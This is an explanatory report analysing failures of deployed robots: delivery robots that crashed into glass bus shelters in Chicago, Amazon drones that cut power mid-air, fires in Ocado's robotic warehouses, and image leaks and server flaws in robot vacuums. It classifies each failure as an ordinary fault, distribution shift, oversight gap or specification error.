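That is about 730 in a million. A fleet that meets 10,000 obstacles a day would average one triple miss every 100 days by the first calculation and about seven a day by the second.

Testing the sensors one at a time would hardly reveal the problem, because each sensor's overall miss rate rises only from 1% to about 1.1%. Engineers need to check whether the sensors miss the same obstacles. If the sensors were independent, the second would miss 1% of the obstacles that the first had missed, but in this example it misses about 8% of them.

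The same numbers show what kind of fourth sensor is worth buying. Suppose the choice is between another light-based sensor with the same weakness and an ultrasonic one that misses 10% of obstacles of every kind, including glass.

| Sensors | Obstacles missed by all, per million |
|---|---|
| Three light-based, if independent | 1 |
| Three light-based, sharing the weakness | 730 |
| Four light-based, sharing the weakness | 656 |
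| Three light-based and one ultrasonic | 73 |

The ultrasonic sensor is ten times worse than the others at detecting an ordinary obstacle, but it removes 90% of the triple misses, while the better light-based sensor removes only 10%. This assumes that the robot stops whenever any sensor signals an obstacle, which causes more needless stops, and a stopped robot can block people.

A remote operator can share this weakness. The Coco operator was supposed to supply the judgement that the software lacked, but an operator watching through the robot's cameras sees the same poor image of the glass. People have the advantage of knowing that bus shelters have glass walls even when they can't see them, but this operator apparently saw the post and still judged the gap beside it to be open.

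### One damaged shelter, two causes

Both crashes look like sensing failures rather than specification errors. A robot with perfect sensing would have avoided the glass under any sensible objective, and Coco's operator presumably would not have steered into a wall visible on the screen.

If Serve's account is right, its crash was mainly a case of distribution shift, because sensors that detected most other obstacles missed clean glass in that light. Kumar compared such events to the "edge cases" of self-driving cars, situations that developers have not yet modelled. That comparison is too lenient for a bus shelter, because Serve had been operating in Chicago for six months, and Hopkins and colleagues cite research on detecting mirrors with laser sensors from as early as 2010. Serve could have foreseen that its robots would meet clean glass, even if it did not foresee this combination of glass,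 light and angle.

Coco's crash was a failure of the human backup, and specifically an oversight gap. The operator was able and authorised to stop the robot but lacked the information to do so, because the image did not show the glass clearly. By Coco's account, the operator also chose the route that caused the crash. It isn't publicly known whether the robot's own obstacle detection could still stop it while a person was steering. If it could, it missed the glass too, and Coco's robot had the same weakness as Serve's.

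### Would the fixes work elsewhere?

Serve changed its software so that robots slow down near bus shelters. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) reports that the company also updated its perception software and hardware, but gives no details. Coco told its operators that robots should never travel through a shelter "regardless of perceived visibility", and gave them more training.

Slowing near a shelter is a useful safeguard because a robot can locate the shelter from a map without detecting the glass, even in rain or poor light. This requires a current map and an accurate estimate of the robot's own position. Slowing also makes a collision less violent, since halving the speed cuts the energy of the impact to a quarter. Serve has not published the new speed, so it's unclear whether a robot would now stop in time or just hit the glass more gently.

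Coco's rule has a similar strength, because operators don't have to use their own judgement when the image is a poor guide. But they have to remember the rule, and Coco has described only training and guidance. Software that blocked routes through mapped shelters would be more reliable.

Like the amendments to the European mower standard, each fix covers only one omitted case, not glass in general. Shop doors, glass railings and a pane that workers are carrying across the sidewalk would all present the same difficulty, and a map of bus shelters would omit most of them. A more general fix would be an ultrasonic sensor, or a rule that a robot must slow down wherever its sensors return no reading, because a missing echo doesn't prove that the way is clear. The rule wouldn't help if the lidar's laser passed through the pane and measured a wall behind it, because the reading would look normal.

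The narrow fixes may have been enough so far, but the evidence is weak. In early September 2026, ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) still mentioned only the two bus-shelter crashes from March. Two crashes are too few to estimate how often such crashes would have happened without the changes.

### Chicago's pilot programme

Chicago's City Council approved a trial of delivery robots in 2022. Coco's first robots appeared in two wards in late 2024, and Serve launched 50 across much of the North and West sides in September 2025. By May 2026 the two companies had about 100 robots in the city.

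In 2025 the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents over nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk, according to Government Technology. The reports can be hard to interpret. One man said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot on his way to catch a bus. A Serve representative said he had walked away with no visible marks, although the company later processed a claim for him. In December 2025 the city added a robot complaint category to its 311 service line, so residents can report incidents without going through the companies.

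Before the crashes, more than 3,600 people had signed a petition against the robots, and Alderman Daniel La Spata had refused to allow them in his ward. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere* reports that 83% of those who answered his poll strongly disagreed with letting the robots in, though people who answer such polls often feel more strongly than their neighbours. Mayor Brandon Johnson took the crashes as a sign that the pilot was "serving its purpose" by showing what needed to improve. The city held the companies responsible for repair costs, and Serve later bought an advertisement on the shelter its robot had broken, with an apology in the name of the robot, Nasir (CBS News' *Delivery robot apologizes for breaking CTA bus shelter* shows the text).

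Coco's robots were still working in Chicago in September 2026. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts.

### Two drones that shut down in the air

Two of Amazon's delivery drones also failed within minutes of each other, and in their case a government agency investigated. Amazon was testing new software on the drones, six-propeller MK30s, at its range in Pendleton, Oregon, on 16 December 2024.

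According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the first drone dropped its package at a dummy house, flew back to the landing pad and began to land. At 217 feet above the ground, it cut power to all its propellers and fell. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same from 183 feet. The crashes destroyed the first drone and injured nobody.

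The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, gave the probable cause of the failure as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", followed by a loss of engine power. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces this finding. The agency also said that the drones had wrongly determined that they had landed, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025). Drones should shut off their propellers after landing, but these drones did so because of a false reading.

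The part about rain is doubtful. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their lidar height sensors more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* points out that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Sensor errors caused by rain would suggest distribution shift. The final report instead supports classifying the crash as an ordinary software fault, since the drones got their altitude wrong in dry weather after an update.

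Weather and dust can still affect such sensors. In January 2025 Amazon paused its commercial drone service. It said the main reason was that dust in Arizona could disturb the altitude readings. The Federal Aviation Administration approved changes to the altitude system in March, and deliveries resumed in April.

### The missing switches and the voting rule

The older MK27 drone had two metal prongs on its underside, called squat switches, that the ground pushed in when the drone landed. One of Bloomberg's three unnamed sources said the MK27 registered a landing only if two of its three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) detected one. Amazon left the switches off the newer MK30. The company had given up on landing in customers' gardens, and the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, but it still has to land at its base.

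The NTSB's statement of probable cause doesn't mention the switches. Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented the crashes. It also said it had found other ways to do the switches' job. Still, if the account of the MK27 is right, a false lidar reading could not have shut down that drone on its own, because both switches would have been off the ground and would have outvoted the lidar. Amazon says it now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident, which was also the principle of the old design.

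An aircraft with landing switches can still falsely detect a landing if its software combines sensor signals badly. In June 2019 an uncrewed test aircraft built by Aurora Flight Sciences began an automatic landing in Manassas, Virginia, and its motors dropped to idle while it was still in the air. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* says the aircraft had squat switches and a detector for sudden jolts, and that a signal from either one was enough to register a landing. Vibration triggered the jolt detector because it was stronger than any the engineers had measured when they set the threshold. The switches could not override the false signal. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, but the landing check did not use it in that test.

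Suppose a drone has three landing sensors that fail independently. On each flight, each sensor has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting a landing while the drone is still in the air and a one in 100 chance of missing a real landing. The drone's chance of making either error depends heavily on how many sensors have to agree.

| Sensors needed to declare a landing | False landings per million flights | Missed landings per million flights |
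|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2,997 | 1 |
| Two of three | 3 | 298 |
| All three | 0.001 | 29,701 |

Failing to detect a landing leaves the propellers spinning on the ground, which is dangerous to anyone nearby, while falsely detecting one in flight makes the aircraft fall. Requiring two of the three sensors to agree is a reasonable compromise. For a robot approaching glass, missing the obstacle is the worse mistake, so it makes sense to stop when any one sensor detects something. These figures again assume that the sensors fail independently, but mud that jammed both squat switches in the landed position would override a working lidar.

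Identical machines share weaknesses, as identical sensors do. Both drones at Pendleton had the faulty software, so the second was vulnerable to the fault that had brought down the first. In October 2025 two more MK30s struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, the second while the crane's operator was still investigating the first impact. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a "systemic problem". The two pairs of crashes may have unrelated causes, but the same precaution could help with both. When a drone is lost without explanation, its operator could immediately divert or ground every other drone that runs the same software or is heading for the same place, without waiting to learn the cause.

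## Two fires in Ocado's robot warehouses

Robots were involved in starting fires at two warehouses belonging to Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells warehouse technology. In February 2019 a fire destroyed its warehouse in Andover, Hampshire, and in July 2021 another damaged a small part of its warehouse in Erith, south-east London. The fires happened even though Ocado can halt its robots more easily than Amazon can ground its drones, because a central computer directs all the robots and they never leave the building.

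### A warehouse without aisles

Ocado keeps groceries in plastic bins, in stacks with no aisles between them. A grid of rails runs across the top. A robot drives along the rails to a stack, lowers a gripper and lifts out the top bin. If the bin they need is further down, robots first move the bins above it to other stacks. They then take that bin to a picking station, where people pack the order. At Erith the stacks are up to 21 bins deep, according to *Hives of activity*, an article in the Royal Academy of Engineering's magazine, Ingenia.

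Andover had two grids, one chilled and one at room temperature. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes each as about 120 metres long, 80 wide and 6 high. Ocado did not design them for people to enter, and the middle of each is about 40 metres from the nearest edge.

Ocado left out the aisles to fit in more goods. In Ocado's patent *Methods, Systems and Apparatus for Controlling Movement of Transporting Devices*, Stadie, Whelan and Brett (2021) explain that aisles take up space that could hold stock, and that robots working from above make them unnecessary.

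It isn't clear how many robots Andover had. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's July 2019 report gives a figure of over 500, but its September follow-up, *Presentation* (2019), gives over 1,000 without explaining the change. IFSEC Global, a fire and security trade site, counts 600 in footage from the warehouse's opening.

### How the controller keeps robots apart

The patent describes a controller that first picks a route for each robot by comparing costs:

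cost = a × time + b × heat

"Heat" is a congestion score for each square of the grid, added up along the route. The weights a and b determine how much extra time a robot will take to avoid traffic. In the patent's example, three routes have times of 20, 23 and 26 and heats of 7,000, 5,400 and 6,800. With weights of 16 on time and 1/16 on heat, the second route has the lowest weighted total, at 705.5 against 757.5 for the first. Doubling the weight on time and halving the weight on heat gives the first route the lowest total, at about 859 against 905 for the second.

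This formula has no term for crashes. The controller prevents them with two rules that it cannot break to save time. It reserves each square on a route for one robot at a time, with some margin for robots that run slightly off schedule. As a robot drives, the controller also clears it to move only a short way ahead, for example for the next three seconds, and each clearance is long enough for the robot to stop within it.

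The controller renews the robot's clearance when it receives a status message from the robot. A few missed messages have no effect, but if messages keep failing to arrive, the clearance expires and the robot stops. The controller then cancels the robot's reservations and replans. It can also broadcast a stop command to a group of robots.

Robots at Erith pass less than a centimetre apart, and the controller contacts each one ten times a second. At four metres a second, the top speed IFSEC Global gives for Andover, a robot travels 40 centimetres between messages. That is too far to rely on last-moment corrections, so the controller has to plan movements that are safe from the start. According to Ingenia, this planning should prevent collisions even when a robot breaks down without warning.

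Stopping is a better safe default here than on a sidewalk, because the controller can route the other robots around the stopped one. Ocado's working software may differ from the patent, but Ingenia describes the same principle of clearances at Erith.

### An hour at Andover

The fire authority's review team had Ocado's camera footage from inside the building, which showed the fire from its start on 5 February 2019.

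| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | An electric arc starts a fire while a robot is charging |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire |
| 02:26 | The sprinklers come on |
| After 02:26 | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again |
| About 02:45 | Staff call the emergency number, 999 |

The authority gives rounded intervals of 30 minutes from ignition to discovery and another 30 from discovery to the call, but no exact time for the call.

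The arc came from a faulty battery charging unit and ignited the plastic lid on top of a robot. Logistics Manager, a trade magazine, quotes Ocado's statement that the lid "serves no practical purpose" and that removing it had not made the robots any less efficient. Ocado could therefore have removed the lid before the fire without losing performance. The company also said the charger was a first-generation model used only at Andover.

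The building had an air-sampling detector, which draws air through pipes to a smoke sensor. It should have given an early warning but did not detect the fire as designed, and the authority's reports don't explain why. IFSEC Global's writer, who has specified such systems for large warehouses, tests them by lighting small fires where the airflow makes detection hardest, and finds that they fail surprisingly often. The Andover fire began at the edge of the room-temperature grid. Ocado later said it would add heat sensors to its room-temperature grids, as it already had in its chilled ones.

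After the engineer saw the fire, Ocado's staff tried to put it out themselves. The insurer, FM Global, had designed the sprinklers to control a fire until firefighters arrived, and had given the building a fire protection award in 2018. Staff turned the sprinklers off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly in that time. Neither of the authority's reports explains why they did this.

Firefighters from Hampshire and six other services fought the fire for four days. They tried hoses, foam and an ultra-high-pressure lance, and cut holes in the roof to reach the flames. Nearby residents had to leave their homes, and the building was a total loss. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reports that the fire cost Ocado £100 million and that the company planned to cut 400 jobs. The site had handled more than 30,000 orders a week, about a tenth of Ocado's capacity. Insurance covered much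 of the loss, including £78.6 million that Ocado Group recorded as income in 2021.

The widely repeated claim that robots were still driving across the grid when fire crews went in is doubtful. It comes from an unnamed firefighter quoted in The Times. Ocado says a safety system immobilised the robots as soon as the fire alarm went off, and it made a legal complaint about the article. The fire service said it was unaware of the firefighter's claim. But even on Ocado's account, stopping the robots depended on the alarm. If nothing set it off before the engineer saw the fire, the robots could have kept working beside the fire for half an hour.

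### Turning off the sprinklers

Staff may, understandably, have turned the sprinklers off because they believed the fire was out and wanted to limit water damage to groceries and electrical equipment. But turning sprinklers off too early could let the fire spread and do far more damage than leaving them on too long.

Suppose five more minutes of water would do £50,000 of damage. If the fire is still burning, turning the water off for those five minutes raises the chance of losing a £100 million building by ten percentage points, an expected loss of £10 million. So turning it off is worthwhile only if there is less than a 0.5% chance that the fire is still burning. If the interruption adds only one percentage point to the risk, that limit rises to 5%. These figures are invented, but it would be hard for anyone to be even 95% sure that a fire is out in a block of tightly packed bins that nobody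 can enter.

Professional firefighters have made the same mistake. In March 1990, according to IFSEC Global, a fire broke out in the roof of a company headquarters in Basingstoke, also in Hampshire. The fire brigade turned off the sprinklers, allegedly because it believed there were none in the roof and that those below were getting in its way. A judge called this "a bad blunder" and held the brigade liable, on the principle that sprinklers should stay on until a fire is completely under control. Like the operator who steered a robot into a Chicago bus shelter, the firefighters apparently acted on a wrong belief about something they could not see.

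Removing the shut-off valve would be unsafe, because sprinklers can leak or go off by accident and need maintenance. A company can instead restrict who may use the valve during a fire, for example by requiring the fire service's agreement. The changes Ocado announced in 2019 were to the lids, smoke detectors and heat sensors. It has since also credited new "protocols", which may include a rule about sprinklers, but it has not published them.

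### Could firefighters have saved the building?

Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority concluded that firefighters could not have prevented a total loss, given the factors that had helped the fire to grow, including the late call and the interruption to the sprinklers. This conclusion leaves open whether the Andover warehouse could still have been saved at 01:41, or even at 02:15. The same document says, more broadly, that it is difficult to see how the loss could have been prevented. That is harder to accept, because the authority had found that only the delay prevented an earlier response.

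The authority was also reviewing its own fire service, so it had an interest in finding that nothing more could have been done. It had a reason to defend sprinklers too, since the July report asked members to reaffirm a policy of promoting them. Neither interest makes the findings wrong, and the team had camera footage and sprinkler system data to support its timeline.

The Business Sprinkler Alliance gave a different account. It said it understood that the sprinklers and firefighters had at first contained the fire, and that it escalated only late on Wednesday afternoon, more than a day later. If so, there may have been a second chance to save the building. The alliance put the start of the fire at about 02:45, roughly when staff called 999, so it may not have known about the first hour. The authority's two reports describe that hour in detail but give no similar timeline for the following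 days, so they don't show whether the fire was ever contained.

### Three robots collide at Erith

On the afternoon of 16 July 2021, a fire started on the grid at Erith. About 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived, and nobody was hurt. The Grocer reports that 15 fire engines and 100 firefighters attended, and that Ocado had to cancel thousands of orders or send them to other sites. Ocado tweeted about the incident just after 6 pm, and the fire was under control by 2:17 the next morning, according to The Independent's *Major fire breaks out at Ocado warehouse after three robots collide*. Firefighters therefore took at least eight hours to control the fire, which damaged less than 1% of the grid.

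Ocado first said that the fire "appears to have been caused" by three robots colliding (quoted in Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse*). Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) named the collision as the cause without hedging, but did not explain why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire.

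No fuller account appears to be public. The patent suggests possible causes, because its rules prevent collisions only if each robot is where the controller has recorded it, its brakes work as the controller's model predicts, and the rails are clear. A software error, a failed wheel or a dropped bin could each break one of these conditions.

Ocado has not said whether the three robots collided at once or one after another. One guess is that two collided first and the third then hit one of them. If the first crash knocked a robot onto a neighbouring track, the third may already have had clearance to drive through the square where it landed. At four metres a second, a robot with three seconds of clearance would travel 12 metres. The controller would have to detect the crash and send a stop command in time for the third robot to brake.

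Ocado Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2021* attributes the limited damage to fire measures introduced after Andover and calls it a sign of a more mature approach to risk. The measures probably helped, but the Erith fire also started on a working afternoon with hundreds of people in the building, while the Andover fire started before two in the morning. Ocado has not said whether a sensor or a person detected the Erith fire first, or how soon.

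The Erith fire suggests that a fire in a grid can be contained. The London Fire Brigade called it "deep seated", much as Hampshire's fire service had described the Andover fire. This time the sprinklers came on, and there are no reports that anyone turned them off.

### What kind of failure was each fire?

The Andover fire began when an ordinary fault caused a charger to arc. No sensible change to the robots' route formula would have prevented the fault, and nothing on record shows that the robots were pursuing a wrong objective.

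The detector's failure is harder to classify. It was a second ordinary fault if a part was broken, or distribution shift if the detector worked but its installers had never tested it with a fire in that position. Either way, nobody knew about the fire for 34 minutes, which was an oversight gap.

After the engineer saw the fire, Ocado's staff knew about it but could not put it out. The fire service, which had the equipment and training, still did not know. A phone call at 02:15 would have alerted them. The staff had authority over the sprinklers and used it without knowing whether the fire was out. People who can intervene also need to know which action is safe when they are unsure.

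Robots that followed the patent's rules exactly would not have collided at Erith, so a specification error probably did not cause the crash. Because no cause has been published, we can't tell whether it was an ordinary fault or distribution shift.

### Is density a choice of objective?

Ocado's own objective was to store as much as possible, and the layout it chose left firefighters with no way into the stacks. According to Ingenia, simulations showed that 21 bins was the best height for a stack, based on factors such as customer demand, available space and the strength of the bins. The article doesn't mention access for firefighters as a factor.

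But Ocado did plan for fire. The patent allows for special placement of flammable goods, and the company paid for detectors and sprinklers. The layout made the warehouse rely more heavily on this automatic protection in place of access. If both systems had worked as intended and staff had left the sprinklers on, the fire would probably have stayed small. By the test used for the other cases, then, the layout was a trade-off rather than a specification error.

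A rough calculation shows why a company might accept this. Three aisles, each two metres wide, across one of Andover's grids would take up 480 of its 9,600 square metres, or 5%. The deepest point in the stacks would then be about 14 metres from an edge instead of 40. Andover was out of action for 30 months, until August 2021. Losing a whole site for that long removes as much capacity as giving up 5% of it for 50 years. Measured by capacity alone, the aisles would be worthwhile only if they prevented more than one total loss every 50 years at each site. They might not prevent any, since fire can cross a two-metre gap and crews might refuse to go between burning stacks six metres high.

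That calculation leaves out the cost of rebuilding, most of which an insurer may pay. It also leaves out the costs to others, including residents who had to leave their homes, workers whose jobs Ocado planned to cut, and the public fire services. If Ocado gave these costs too little weight when it chose the layout, its own objective was misspecified, even though its robots' objective was not. Ocado has not published how it weighed them.

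Ocado is still building warehouses of this type. Ocado Group (2026) announced one in July for a European retailer, with a newer model of robot and a system that picks items directly on the grid. If automated picking means fewer people work on site, someone is less likely to notice a fire that the detectors miss, as the engineer did at Andover.

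## Robot vacuums that exposed the inside of homes

Robot vacuums drive through bedrooms and bathrooms. iRobot and other makers have added cameras to many of them so that they can recognise pet waste and other obstacles. Strangers have seen inside people's homes because companies passed on images to train recognition software, and because poor security let outsiders look through the robots' cameras.

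### How one photograph got out

In 2020 a development version of the Roomba j7 photographed a woman sitting on the toilet in a test home. Two years later, MIT Technology Review obtained screenshots of that picture and 14 others from private online groups. One showed the face of a boy of eight or nine. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) summarises the investigation, and Eileen Guo, who reported the investigation, traces the route of the images in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023). The terms in the table come mainly from agreements that testers shared for a follow-up article, MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023).

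| Where the image was | Who could see it | What testers had agreed to | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test home | Nobody yet | Filming during cleaning | Deleting pictures of people |
| iRobot's servers | iRobot staff with access | Use in machine learning | Removing pictures of people before sharing |
| Scale AI, a labelling company | Its staff with access | Processing by vetted outside companies | Telling testers that people would look |
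| Labeller in Venezuela | A gig worker | No explicit mention of human viewers | A barrier to copying the image |
| Private Facebook and Discord groups | Other labellers | Nothing that allowed this | Anyone watching for leaks |

Testers were the only safeguard in the home against recording anything sensitive. iRobot put a sticker on each robot warning that it was recording, and asked testers to remove anything sensitive from its path, "including children". That is hard to do when a robot drives around a family home several times a week for weeks. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objected that one tester was consenting for everybody in the household.

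iRobot could have used software for this. It told Marketplace that the j series robots it sells immediately delete any image in which they detect a person, which the development robots evidently did not do. A robot that is still learning to recognise objects may be bad at recognising people, but iRobot could also have filtered the images on its servers. It sent Scale AI about two million of them.

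The labellers may not have needed the picture of the woman. According to Guo, the screenshot included a note not to tag it because it was only there for context. PetaPixel reports that her face was hidden in the main picture but visible in a strip of smaller ones below, so if someone hid it to protect her, they missed the other copies.

The labellers posted the images to get help identifying objects in homes very different from those in Venezuela. They had set up the groups to swap advice about labelling and pay. A supervised place to ask questions might have removed much of their reason to post. iRobot and Scale AI both acknowledge that the posts broke their agreements, but a contract can't stop a worker from taking a screenshot, and there is no sign that either company noticed the leak before journalists asked about it.

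### Whether the testers consented

iRobot replied that the images came from modified test robots, which it never sold, and from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed agreements. Colin Angle, its chief executive, argued that the company needed such images to train its software. iRobot had at least asked volunteers instead of quietly using its customers' images, and Guo said she was a little relieved to learn this.

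Nearly a dozen people who had tested robots for iRobot between 2019 and 2022 told MIT Technology Review they felt misled. Many had known the robot was filming, but not that people would study the images. iRobot's main agreement allowed it to use images for "internal training, including machine learning and object detection". iRobot did not explain in the agreement that this training depends on people looking at the images and labeling what is in them.

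How much testers understood depended largely on what they already knew about AI. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, expected people to label his videos and thought iRobot had handled the disclosure responsibly. Greg, a software engineer who had tested more than 50 products, expected people to look only at cases the software couldn't handle. Other testers admitted they had only skimmed the terms. Even Igor objected that a contractor had been able to export the images.

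Testers received gift cards worth $30 to $120. One tester, whom the magazine calls B, got $30 for data the robot collected daily for three months, or about 33 cents a day.

The public still does not know what the woman in the photograph had signed. An iRobot spokesman said that tests involving labelling had their own terms, and that the testers who complained may not have taken part in the project behind the leak. iRobot refused to release the agreements for the 15 images. It says it notified the people in the images, but it did not answer when asked whether it would notify other testers. It ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine's first enquiry.

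Product reviews had given no warning. Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*, a privacy guide for shoppers, quotes a security review of another model, the Roomba i3, that had found no issues at all. Reviewers can't find out what happened to a vacuum's training images by testing the finished product.

### Ecovacs and its customers' images

In October 2024, Australia's ABC News reported that Ecovacs, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums, was training its AI on photos, videos and voice recordings from paying customers who had joined a product improvement programme. Ecovacs's privacy policy allowed it to keep and use recordings even after the owner had deleted them in the app, according to *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI*.

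In a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (2024), the company replied that the robot anonymises the data before uploading it. How much this protects people depends on what the robot removes, since a photo without the owner's name can still identify her if it shows her face.

*What your robot vacuum knows about you*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, found that some other makers share data with outside companies for storage or customer service. Others say they share none, and some did not answer.

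In May 2024 intruders also took control of several Ecovacs robots in American homes. ABC News reported that they shouted racist abuse at a Minnesota family through one robot's speaker and used another to chase a dog around a house in Los Angeles. Ecovacs blamed passwords stolen from other services, but security researchers had already shown that the PIN protecting the video feed could be bypassed. In January 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published an advisory titled *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities*.

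### One credential for 7,000 homes

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers, then connected to them with his own vacuum's credential. The servers accepted that credential for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He could see live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans. A tweet reproduced in the article gives the number of robots as above 10,000, possibly because his results also included some DJI batteries that used the same servers.

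DJI had encrypted the connection between each robot and its servers, but this did not stop one customer from gaining access to other people's robots. The servers checked that he was a genuine customer but not which robot was his.

Suppose, using invented odds, that there is a one in 10,000 chance each year that somebody hostile gets the credential of any given robot in a group of 7,000. If each credential opens only one robot, intruders will reach an average of 0.7 homes a year. If any credential opens every robot, there is about a 50% chance each year that all 7,000 homes are exposed, for an average of about 3,500. The real odds in the second case are worse, because an intruder can get a credential by buying a robot.

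Azdoufal reported the flaw to The Verge, which alerted DJI. The company says it had already found the problem in late January and fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February. But DroneXL (2026), citing The Verge, reports that shortly after a DJI spokeswoman said the flaw was fixed, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still exposed. The first update had not reached all of DJI's servers. At least one other weakness remained on 17 February.

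DJI later said in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it had fully resolved the server problem and had found no evidence that anyone misused data. It attributed the detected activity "primarily" to security researchers, which leaves open whether some of it came from others.

### SharkNinja's four months

SharkNinja's servers had a similar weakness. A credential from one compromised Shark vacuum could give access to other vacuums in the same cloud region, including their live video, home maps and wifi passwords on some models. A security researcher who uses the name tokay0 reported this to the company in March 2026. Tokay0 published the details on 13 July, after the usual 90-day waiting period had passed without a fix, according to CyberInsider.

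In 24 hours, the researcher tokay0 counted more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region. About 674,000 of the robots gave a response suggesting that they would accept outside commands. Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026) describes the 674,000 figure as the result of a probe, but Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) reports that tokay0 observed the robots' traffic without testing each one. The figure is therefore an estimate of how many robots were vulnerable. There is no public evidence that anybody attacked them.

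Rogerson reports that SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July. The company told Vacuum Wars on 24 July that it had "completely addressed" the problem. The fix came about four months after the private report and one week after the public one, although it required only a change to the company's own cloud settings, according to Tom's Hardware.

That timing suggests that publicity prompted SharkNinja to act, although the company has not explained the delay. SharkNinja promises in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to resolve reports quickly but offers no reward for them. DJI paid $30,000 to the researcher who found the Romo flaw.

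### Security faults or a wrong objective?

The vacuums cleaned as their makers intended in all four cases, so the robots' own objectives were not at fault. The development Roombas also recorded images as iRobot intended. It is still unclear whether the companies' objectives were wrong.

These incidents can be read as ordinary security and contract failures, in which DJI and SharkNinja set up their servers badly and labellers in Venezuela broke confidentiality rules. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 521* gives this reading some support because it classifies the Roomba leak as unintentional and caused by people. However, the classification was automated, and it dates the problem to after deployment even though the robots were prototypes. On this reading, the companies need better access controls and stricter contracts but don't need to change their goals.

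The other reading is that the companies rewarded accurate recognition but attached no penalty to collecting the images used to achieve it. iRobot's pet-waste guarantee penalized the company when recognition failed, but iRobot is not known to have promised testers anything similar if their images leaked. Guo also found that iRobot objected to the images appearing online but saw nothing wrong with showing people's faces to contractors.

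Applying the test for a specification error to the company can help to choose between these readings. Suppose that every server had checked credentials properly and everybody had kept to their contracts. The DJI and SharkNinja exposures and the intrusions into Ecovacs robots would not have happened, so these were ordinary faults. The Roomba pictures would never have reached Facebook, but a labeller would still have seen the woman on the toilet, because iRobot's process sent him the picture. Ecovacs could still have kept photos that its customers had deleted. The second reading fits these last two harms better, at least for people who had not knowingly accepted them.

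iRobot gave privacy some weight, since it paid volunteers, warned them about the filming and bound its contractors to secrecy. But it may have given privacy too little weight. This is an inference from how the process worked, because nobody outside the company knows what targets its engineers had.

A simple model shows what a price on images would change. Suppose that each doubling of the number of training images is worth $100,000 to a vacuum maker. With n images, one more is then worth

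100,000 / (n × ln 2) ≈ 144,000 / n dollars

If labelling costs five cents an image, the company will stop labelling when another image adds only five cents of training value, at about 2.9 million images. Suppose each image also causes an average of 45 cents of expected harm to the people whose home it shows. If the company had to pay for that harm, it would stop at about 290,000 images. It would lose about $330,000 in training value but prevent about $1.2 million of harm and save $130,000 on labelling.

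The company could do better still by choosing which images to keep. Suppose one image in 20 shows people, and these images account for all the harm, at $9 each. Deleting them from the original 2.9 million would prevent $1.3 million of harm and cost the company only about $7,400 in training value, because pictures of people add little to what a robot learns about socks and cables. A filter that missed 5% of them would still let about 7,000 through, so the company would also need to limit who could open the images.

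A company that pays nothing for collecting images has little reason to build even this cheap filter. Igor made much the same point about the law, writing that "only hard economic incentives will make companies focus on this".

Most of these cases also involved a gap in oversight. The testers could have stopped the robot but did not know where its pictures went, and an ordinary owner had no way to tell that a stranger was watching through the camera. SharkNinja, by contrast, knew about the flaw from March and could have fixed it, so its delay reflects its priorities.

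### What the rules require

The main new American rule depends on where a robot is made. Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they go on sale, and the FCC may not approve equipment on its "Covered List" for reasons of national security. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to this list, on the instructions of security agencies. The agencies warned that hostile parties could take control of the robots remotely or use them to watch Americans.

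The rule covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, including the dock, and have sensors, navigation software and a network connection. The FCC has confirmed that this includes vacuums, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. The rule also covers robot mowers. Shops can still sell models the FCC has already approved, and people can keep using the ones they own.

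O'Neal reports in *Did the U.S. Really Just Ban Roombas?* that the agencies cited the Romo case as an example. TechSpot points out that DJI did not sell the Romo in the United States. The Roomba images, however, passed through the servers of a Massachusetts company, and SharkNinja is based in the same state.

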